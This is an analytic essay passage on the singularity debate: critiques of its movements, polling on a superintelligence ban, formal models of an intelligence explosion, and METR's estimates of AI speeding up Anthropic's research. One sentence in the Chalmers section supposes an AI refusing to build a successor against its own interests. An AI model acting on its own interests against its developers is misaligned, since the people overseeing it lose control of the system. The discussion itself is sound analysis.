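Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, think trying to build AGI is a mistake. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermism is the view that our effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Torres used to be a longtermist and gave up the view partly because of reading about utopian movements that became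 violent.

Gebru and Torres (2024), summarised by Jaiswal (2025) in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, trace these movements through transhumanism to twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. They argue that discriminatory attitudes have survived along with the ideas, for instance in a preoccupation with IQ.

They also argue that the race to AGI draws attention and money away from people whom AI is already harming. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru cited artists whose work companies have taken and Kenyan workers traumatised by filtering ChatGPT's output. She called the promise of utopia and the warning of apocalypse "two sides of the same coin", because both cast the same small group as humanity's saviours. She said that when CNN asked the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton about her concerns over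 language models, he called them minuscule compared with his own. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch has similar worries about priorities, and its *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) points to the $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research.

An idea's history doesn't show whether it is right, since Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also helped to found modern statistics. Gebru and Torres make a better argument in the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduced. They argue that engineers can properly test a system only if someone has defined its uses, so they want engineers to build only "well-defined, well-scoped systems". That would rule out the AGI that all five accounts rely on. Developers can reply that they test general systems for particular dangers, such as help with hacking, but those tests cover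 only the dangers somebody thought of.

Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, agrees that many people in Silicon Valley share unspoken assumptions, but complains that Torres treats them as if they shared all their beliefs. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it costs lives. Brennan compares the two to Republicans and Democrats, who both believe in liberal democracy and agree on little else. Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts, because anyone who expects AI to threaten extinction within 30 years will worry about it, whatever their philosophy.

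Torres cites an estimate that 10^58 people could live in the future. If all of them count equally, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10^48 is worth ten billion lives on average, which is more than everyone now alive. By this reasoning, almost any harm to present people looks small, and Torres asks what would be ruled out if the end is paradise. Brennan answers that longtermists generally regard such arguments as paradoxes to solve and don't act on them, and that their funders also support charities for people alive today. This seems to be a fair description of how most of them behave, but it means that protecting present people depends on longtermists having the good sense not to act on the arithmetic.

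Brennan also objects that Torres has called for slowing or halting technological innovation without explaining what life would then be like. For most of history only half of all children lived to 15, and now 96% do. People who reject the singularity still have to explain how they would continue such progress.

### Is it a religion?

Gebru calls the movement a "secular religion", and others have developed the comparison. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil follow the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In his account, readers of both feel out of place in the present world, expect a perfect one to replace it, and hope to live there in new bodies, but Moravec and Kurzweil replace resurrection with copying a mind into a machine.

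In *A Superlative Schema* (Amor Mundi, 2007), the critic Dale Carrico compared advocates' hopes to the attributes of God. He matched superintelligence with omniscience, vastly extended powers and lifespans with omnipotence, and superabundance with perfect goodness. He thought these hopes distract people from ordinary science, health care and politics. One commenter replied that distant forecasts can matter now. If today's five-year-olds might live for a thousand years and today's fifty-year-olds could not, the commenter argued, that would be a reason to put more effort into saving the children.

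Yudkowsky's early writing partly supports Geraci's comparison. He called the best outcome "Apotheosis", meaning becoming a god, and said he was working to end pain, tyranny and old age permanently. But he also feared attracting religious followers. One of his principles was that the singularity is a natural event, which people would have to bring about with technology. He said believers who expected it to fulfil a prophecy were welcome if they kept that belief to themselves, and that anyone whose real aim was Armageddon should call himself an "Armageddonist".

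By 2007 the comparison to religion annoyed Yudkowsky. He described "geek religion" as a fourth meaning of the singularity, invented by people who had absorbed none of the three real theses. He thought a school of thought needs an argument, not just a definition. By that standard, calling the singularity a religion only labels it, without showing which step of Good's reasoning fails. Brennan takes the charge more cheerfully, and is "all for religion" if it means working together for a better world.

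Yudkowsky is right that the likeness can't refute a forecast, but it is still a useful warning. People who long for something tend to accept weak evidence for it and explain away missed dates, and several advocates of the singularity have missed dates they predicted.

### Asking the public

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a Statement on Superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, as well as Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and evangelical leaders. The Center for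 AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the total at more than 50,000.

The second condition requires actual consent, so the kind ruler that nobody chose would fail it, even after perfectly extrapolating what everyone wanted.

The signatories don't agree about what they signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Both readings fit the text, which proposes a global prohibition with conditions for lifting it. Some signatories seem to see no reason to lift it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary", and several others wanted AI tools for specific problems instead. That is close to what Gebru and Torres want, although Gebru has criticised the Future of Life Institute for its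 earlier letter calling for a pause.

Advocates mostly object to a halt, and say less about consent. Amodei has called a halt infeasible and undesirable, and Goertzel has long thought that governments would not ban AGI. Sutton opposes fear-driven "centralized control" and prefers cooperation between people or machines with different goals, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. These arguments concern whether a prohibition would work or do harm, and don't show that a company may risk everyone's lives without their consent.

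In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64% of Americans surveyed said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that figure counts everyone who did not choose the fastest option as an opponent, including people who were unsure. In the institute's fuller analysis (2025), most people nevertheless expected superhuman AI to arrive.

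The institute has a stake in the answer, but other pollsters have found much the same. In a Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down, and 9% preferred speed. An Economist/YouGov poll reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast.

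Support for a ban is harder to measure. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters. *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. But most respondents preferred measures for safe deployment to either an outright ban or leaving companies alone, according to the institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds of voters backed a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause AI development until there are guardrails and to ban superintelligence completely. Some voters may have backed the whole package because they liked the pause, so this doesn't show that two-thirds want a permanent ban.

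These questions are mostly about safety and speed. They provide little evidence about whether people would want superintelligence if it were safe, or would choose to merge with it, and "strong public buy-in" depends on that. The Statement also doesn't specify how much support is enough or whose support counts, and Americans are about 4% of the people who would bear the risk.

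## Arguments for and against an intelligence explosion

Most advocates of a positive singularity, and many people who want to prohibit superintelligence, assume that AI will improve itself rapidly once it can do AI research. I. J. Good argued for this in a few sentences. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument with explicit premises, which makes it easier to see where a sceptic can disagree.

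### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
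4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of the argument has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a ban. Chalmers is cautious about timing. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

Chalmers gives two main reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Someone could answer that evolution needed enormous luck, or that some part of the mind isn't physical, but Chalmers sees little evidence for either. Other philosophers object that a simulated brain might not understand anything.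 He sets this aside by judging intelligence only by behaviour, because a machine that designs better machines will transform the world whether or not it understands what it is doing.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce geniuses. Simulating a brain isn't clearly extendible either, since a more accurate simulation only gets closer to the original. Machine learning is a better candidate, because people can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so this premise looks stronger than it did in 2010. A sceptic who rejects it would have to argue that human intelligence happens to lie near a limit, either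 on how intelligent anything can be or on what people can build.

The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than its designer, then after 49 generations the AI would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the system that began the process. But if the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the total gain would be only about 21%, however many generations followed.

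These percentages make sense only if intelligence can be measured on a scale. Chalmers admits that if intelligence explodes on one measure, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it doesn't. He therefore requires a measure that fits what people ordinarily mean by "far more intelligent".

Chalmers gives little evidence for proportionality. He compares Alan Turing with an average person, and says that a relatively small difference in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer when the average person would design nothing important. He also thinks a 10% gain would probably lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain larger. A journal published 26 responses to his paper, but none concentrated on this thesis. In a reply also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers said he found this mildly disappointing.

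### Which abilities would explode, and what could stop them

Chalmers shows that the argument works even if intelligence is not a single thing, as long as one capacity, such as programming ability, makes a system better at creating systems with more of that capacity. Other abilities would then explode only if they grew along with that capacity. He finds this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

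AI could become vastly better at programming without becoming any wiser or kinder, which is a serious concern for anyone who hopes for a positive singularity. Chalmers partly answers this by suggesting that a brilliant designer, even if not happy itself, may be better at designing happy systems. The designer would still have to want to design them.

David Chalmers expects that if anything prevents an intelligence explosion, it will most likely be a lack of will or active prevention. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the American government would probably not try to prevent human-level AI, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. An AI more intelligent than people might also refuse to create a successor if it judged that doing so was against its interests.

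Chalmers claims only that superintelligence will come if there are no defeaters. An effective treaty against superintelligence would be a defeater, as would a shortage of energy or money, so his conclusion could be correct even if no intelligence explosion ever happened.

### Yudkowsky's reactor

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated proportionality as a question about investment. An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which let it think better. He called these gains the "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

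His main illustration is the first artificial nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in a rackets court at the University of Chicago in December 1942. A neutron can split a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons, and the chain reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new one on average. In Fermi's reactor the average was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until his team shut it down after 28 minutes, by which time the number had grown about 16,000-fold.

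The growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the average had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of a chain reaction depends on the delay between generations as well as on the average. Fermi could run the experiment safely because he understood uranium well enough to calculate beforehand when the reaction would become self-sustaining. Yudkowsky thought that nobody understood AI well enough to make the equivalent calculation, but that people might still work out roughly which of these outcomes to expect:

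| Return on reinvestment | Argument for it | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Well below 1: a "fizzle" | Small gains in performance need exponentially more computing power. | AIs as able as the mathematician John von Neumann would cost more than they were worth, and life would go on much as before. |
| Slightly above 1: a "combustion" | The world is already full of clever people reinvesting their discoveries, and its economy grows roughly exponentially. | Growth would speed up gradually, perhaps until the world economy doubled every month to a year. |
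| Far above 1: an "explosion" | People have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge or redesign their own brains, but an AI could. | An AI would improve itself very quickly, before it needed any new chip factories. |

An intelligence explosion could fizzle if an AI's improvement grew only with the logarithm of the thinking put into it. Suppose that a million units of thinking improve an AI by the base-10 logarithm of a million, which is 6 units. If the AI adds those 6 units to its next effort, the result is the logarithm of 1,000,006, or about 6.000003, so the first improvement adds almost nothing to the second.

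Yudkowsky attributed the combustion view roughly to Robin Hanson and favoured the explosion view himself. He argued that evolution did not need exponentially more time to get from one kind of early human to the next. This suggests that natural selection had not run into steep diminishing returns by the time it produced us. The argument is weaker evidence about engineers, who work differently and would start from where evolution stopped.

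He also pointed out that an AI that meets an obstacle may look for a way around it, unlike a pile of uranium, which never pushes a control rod back out.

### A growth model

Economists have a standard model of research that makes the disagreement more precise. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and let R be the amount of research effort. Then

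growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it, software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives

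growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

The outcome depends on the returns to research, r = λ/β. If r is greater than 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If r is less than 1, progress slows down even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing. Researchers can try to estimate r before AI takes over the research, because when research effort grows steadily, each doubling of effort eventually brings r doublings of efficiency.

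Suppose that β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. Each doubling then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before:

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times | The same | 1.23 times |
| Sixth doubling | 3 months | 6 months | 17 months |
| Time for a thousandfold improvement | 35 months | 5 years | 15 years |
| Time for endless doublings | 46 months | Forever | Forever |

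At r = 1.2, the shrinking intervals add up to a finite total, just as a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to one. The model therefore predicts infinite efficiency after about 46 months, which is impossible, so some limit must stop the growth before then. At r = 0.7 there is no explosion, but software still improves a thousandfold in 15 years without any growth in human effort or computing power.

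In 1996 Yudkowsky gave a more extreme argument, which Chalmers quotes. If computing speed doubles every two years of work and computers do the work, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the third takes six months, and the whole series is over in four years. This is the model with λ = 1 and β = 0, so it assumes that ideas never get harder to find.

### Three types of explosion

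AI could improve things other than software. In the Forethought report *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish explosions by how much of the industry AI has to automate. They measure progress in "effective compute", which counts better software as extra computing power.

| Type | What AI has automated | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement |
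|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All research at AI companies | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12 times |
| AI-technology | Also the research and design behind chips | Many months to produce a stock of new chips | 75% | 10^18 times |
| Full-stack | Also the building and running of chip factories, including mining | Years to build a factory | 90% | 10^23 times |

The chances in the table exclude regulation, war and other human obstacles, so the overall chances would be lower. They increase down the table because each type adds a feedback loop to the ones above it. Chip factories are the simplest case. If robots can build every part of the process, including more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much. Any improvement in the robots' design then makes growth accelerate, unless raw materials become too hard to extract.

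The evidence on software is much weaker. The report cites estimates by the research group Epoch that put r between 0.8 and 3.5 in several areas of AI, and a central estimate of 1.2 from Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If β = 1 and the first doubling takes six months, infinitely many doublings would fit into about seven months at r = 3.6, while at r = 0.4 the sixth doubling alone would take four years. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that researchers have only very imperfect measures of the effort put into AI software and the resulting progress.

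The delays also conflict with the simple growth model. At r = 1.2, software would be doubling every three months by the sixth doubling, about as long as it takes to train a new AI model. Researchers can improve an AI model more quickly after training, and one training run can include several improvements at once. But the later doublings, which would take days or even hours in the growth model, could happen only if AI also found much faster ways to train AI models.

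Davidson and colleagues estimate the room for improvement in software by comparing AI with people. They suppose that training the first AI as able as the best humans will take about 10^29 calculations, and that a human's learning takes about 10^24, so matching the brain would make training 100,000 times more efficient. They guess that software could then become another ten million times more efficient. The comparison with the brain is some evidence that large gains are possible, but the rest is close to guesswork. In the comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the author said the method was mostly to ask people how large the gains could be, and called the results "especially speculative". He agreed that a much wider range would be fair, which would also raise the estimated chance of the most dramatic explosions.

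A trillionfold improvement may be less extreme than it sounds. In recent years, each thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced a jump about as large as the one from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-3. If that relationship held, a software explosion would add four such jumps, better chip technology another two, and more chip factories between two and five. These changes would be very large, but nobody knows whether four jumps beyond human level would produce a mind as far above ours as ours is above a mouse's.

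Davidson and colleagues consider three scenarios fairly plausible:

- **Gradual:** software and chip research aren't enough, so progress accelerates slowly as robots build more factories.
- **Bumpy:** software improves rapidly about a thousandfold and then stalls until better and more numerous chips become available.
- **Rapid:** software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips.

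The bumpy scenario makes it hard to give a yes or no answer to whether there will be an intelligence explosion. People could live through a frightening year of progress, conclude when it stopped that the sceptics had been right, and then face a second explosion some years later.

### Thorstad on running out of easy ideas

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) grants that AI may approach human intelligence, but denies that its intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He considers the prediction of such growth an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth so often stops. In 1960, a well-known model of world population implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and in 2026 there are a little over eight billion people.

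Thorstad argues against a stronger claim than the one Chalmers defends. If AI+ doubled in intelligence at a steady rate of once every ten years, it would be 100 times more intelligent within 70 years. That would be too slow for the explosion Thorstad describes, but it would fit within the "decades" that Chalmers allows, so a person can consistently accept Chalmers's conclusion and reject a sudden takeoff.

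Thorstad's best-supported objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the slow fish in the shallows first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s the same amount produced less than one. Computer chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but only because companies increased their research effort about eighteenfold. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the research problems themselves, whoever works on them.

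The growth model already includes this difficulty as β, and Thorstad acknowledges that many defenders of an explosion build it into their models. An explosion then depends on whether the supply of researchers grows fast enough to make up for it. His own example of computer chips suggests that it can. An eighteenfold increase in effort is a little over four doublings. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over the same period. That makes r about 5, which agrees with Davidson and colleagues' estimate for chip technology. Although research productivity fell sharply, progress could still have accelerated if AI had supplied all the effort.

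This doesn't show that AI will do the same. Much of the extra effort in chip research consisted of expensive equipment, which AI researchers would not supply just by thinking. Some fields, such as drug research, do far worse than chips. r can also fall as researchers use up the easy ideas, so even a good estimate from the past may not hold over a trillionfold improvement.

Thorstad makes a similar criticism of Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average person. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were most plentiful, so his example can't show that returns stay high later. Thorstad also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. This second criticism is less serious, because Chalmers can restate his argument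 in terms of design ability alone. But he would then need evidence that better designers create better designers, which Turing's example doesn't provide because his machines designed nothing.

Thorstad applies the same test to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom calculates the speed of progress by dividing the effort going into AI ("optimization power") by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). In one example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Bostrom lists ways progress could be easy for a time, such as giving an AI a much larger library to learn from. Thorstad finds several of these plausible but replies that the improvements are limited in size, and that Bostrom needs a reason to expect them to continue.

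### Bottlenecks, limits and scales

Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. If AI can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the last tenth, the whole becomes only ten times faster. This is a good argument against infinite growth, but research that goes ten times faster would still make a decade's progress in a year, the rate Altman had in mind when he wrote that things would obviously be different. Researchers can also sometimes replace a slow step with a different method, as Yudkowsky's comparison with uranium suggests.

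The two sides also disagree less about whether physical limits will stop growth than about how much will change before then. Thorstad points out that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that packing more of them together makes chips harder to cool and more expensive to make. Davidson and colleagues accept that there are limits, but think chips could become about 100 times better with present technology and perhaps a million times better before they reached a basic physical limit on energy efficiency.

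Another objection is that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance. Thorstad cites research on chess, the board game Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, and that few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

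He is right that computing power and intelligence are not proportional, but whether progress is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. In the Elo system used for chess and Go, a player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow about tenfold every decade. Chalmers's warning about scales therefore applies to sceptics too. An explosion depends on how much better the AI becomes at research, which a chess rating does not measure.

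### Chollet on brains and their surroundings

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues that intelligence emerges from a brain, a body and an environment working together, so improving only the brain won't achieve much. In a summary of his essay on the impossibility of an intelligence explosion, quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he says that our environment, not our brain, is now the bottleneck to our intelligence, and that most of human intelligence lies in our civilisation.

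History supports part of this. People who lived 20,000 years ago had brains much like ours, but none of them could have built a computer, because they lacked the necessary mathematics, tools and help from other people.

MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) makes the opposite comparison, between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have smaller brains than humans and far less power to shape the world. Civilisation can't explain that difference in power, because chimpanzees could not have built a civilisation or learned to run ours.

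Both comparisons are fair, because culture explains most of the difference between past and present people, while brains explain most of what separates people from chimpanzees. Chollet's argument is therefore strongest against a lone machine that thinks its way to superintelligence in isolation. It is weaker against millions of AIs that have learned from most of what people have written, can use our tools and can share discoveries. Those AIs would already have an environment, and could improve both it and themselves. But they would still have to wait for real-world results to answer some of their questions.

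### Can thinking replace computing power?

AI researchers answer questions mostly through experiments, and experiments need computers. Researchers often can't tell whether a new training method works until they train a model with it. If a company had a million brilliant AI researchers but no more chips than before, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to use the chips.

Economists would describe this with a formula that combines two inputs. Let L be the amount of thinking and K the computing power available for experiments, and suppose that they are equally important at the start:

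R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, each input is essential and a shortage of either limits the result. As ρ approaches zero, R approaches the square root of K × L, and more thinking always helps, though less each time. The table shows how many times faster research would go if thinking increased and computing power stayed the same:

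| Increase in thinking | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Without limit | 2 | 32 | Without limit |

If ρ is −1, even unlimited intelligence would only double the pace of research, so a software explosion couldn't get far. If ρ is −0.2, research could become up to 32 times faster, which would feel like an explosion for a while.

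Even when ρ is zero, the shortage of computing power lowers r. Suppose someone measured r as 1.2 while thinking and computing power were growing together. If AI increased only the thinking, R would rise with the square root of A, and the effective r would be 0.6, well below 1. Davidson and Houlden intend their estimate of 1.2 to count thinking alone, so it should already allow for this. A sceptic can reasonably doubt that they made the adjustment correctly, because small changes to it would move r below 1.

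Defenders of a software explosion reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. They add that cleverer researchers can choose better experiments, stop failing ones earlier and learn more from each result. They also argue that if computing power runs out, AI can help design and build more chips, which leads to the slower kinds of explosion.

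The argument that efficiency gains will allow more experiments depends on which experiments matter. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, a thousandfold gain in efficiency lets them run a thousand times as many experiments. But some methods work on small models and fail on large ones. If only experiments on models nearly as large as the best current ones are informative, and companies use each gain in efficiency to train still larger models, the number of useful experiments may hardly rise.

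Past data can't easily settle the dispute because AI companies have usually added researchers and computers at the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects. A company could learn more by giving similar teams very different amounts of computing power for the same research problem and comparing their results.

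## Evidence on how far AI speeds up AI research

AI already does part of the research at the leading AI companies, so people look there for early signs of an intelligence explosion. They have measured how much of the work AI does, how much faster it makes the people who use it, and whether a company's models are improving faster as a result. The results vary widely because these are different quantities. Suppose coding takes up a quarter of a researcher's week and AI makes her eight times faster at it. If the rest of her work takes as long as before, she gets only 1.28 times as much research done.

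### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how far AI had taken over its research. By this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work. If they gave AI too much credit, the 26% is too high. Outsiders can't check the ratings because they can't see the work. A constant bias would distort the trend less, since it would have raised the February figure too.

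The speed-up is hard to infer from this share. If people would have spent 26% of their time on the work that Claude led, and Claude did it instantly, research would go about 35% faster. This calculation leaves out any help Claude gives with the other 74%. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude has already taken on.

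OpenAI's "research intern" is a reason to doubt this assumption. By the company's own count, people still had to intervene in more than half of the agents' longer successful tasks. These interventions could be anything from a one-line correction to a new plan, so we can't tell from this figure how much human time the agents saved. But a success rate alone would overstate how independently they work.

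### How much faster people work

Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring it requires evidence from inside AI companies. For example, it reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argued that if each line of code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done (Kwa 2026). He added that colleagues disagreed, and that Claude had checked his mathematics but no human besides him had.

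How much AI coding speeds up research depends on how much research relies on coding. In one common economic formula, eight times as much code multiplies research output by 8 raised to the power of coding's share. Output doubles if that share is a third, but rises by only about half if it is a fifth. The assumed quality of the code matters as much, because AI can easily write more code than a task needs. If half of the new code were unnecessary, the real increase in code would be fourfold, and with a share of a third, output would rise by about 60%. The Decoder reported the eightfold figure but called the real productivity gain unclear.

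Staff surveys give higher numbers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines a claim that Anthropic's Mythos model had made its staff four times as productive. If that were literally true, Anthropic should be equally happy for its technical staff to give up all AI assistance and instead work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. The author considered a gain of that size very unlikely.

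People also report larger gains in speed than in the value of their work. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. This makes sense if AI helps most with tasks people would otherwise have skipped. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR had tentative reasons to think the answers were too high.

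An experiment should be more reliable than a survey. In 2025 METR had experienced programmers do some tasks with AI and others without, chosen at random. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster, so surveys probably overstate the gain. In a later version of the experiment, METR (2026) found that programmers were withholding the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, and that some of the keenest users of AI were not taking part. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made people less willing to work without AI, but it attributed the problem mainly to their higher expectations of AI. It therefore regarded its new estimate of the gain as probably a lower bound.

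### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Even an accurate measure of how much faster people work would not show whether the whole company was progressing faster. METR tried to measure the company's overall progress directly. It examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its conclusions on 5 November. According to Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length, METR could see test scores for unreleased models and data on computing power and staff numbers. It also interviewed about 15 key people.

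The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's adaptation of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. METR found that Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace, but said it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

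METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration. In a passage quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion, it guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". Other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI was mostly helping them and was not yet doing much research entirely by itself.

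The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration. It doesn't mean that AI does 80% of the research or makes research 80% faster. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI alone would therefore have raised the pace to about 1.72 times what it was.

In a system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) published in September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. METR's central estimate is compatible with this finding, because it implies that AI alone sped up progress 1.72 times, which is less than double. Estimates near the top of METR's range would conflict with it. If the overall pace had risen 2.8 times, AI alone would have sped up progress about 2.4 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had put the overall acceleration at 1.7 times,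 and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

Some of METR's staff drew a stronger conclusion. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public report understated the acceleration.

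Anthropic's staff gave far larger numbers in informal polls. Those who used the most capable internal model reported being, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company for relying on this kind of evidence, objecting to the staff survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing.

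The polls could still be right about individuals. In the earlier formula for thinking and computing power, twelve times as much thinking makes research only about 1.8 times faster if ρ is −1, and 3.5 times faster if ρ is 0. A twelvefold gain for each researcher and a doubling for the company could therefore both be true, although neither is evidence for the other.

### What outsiders can check

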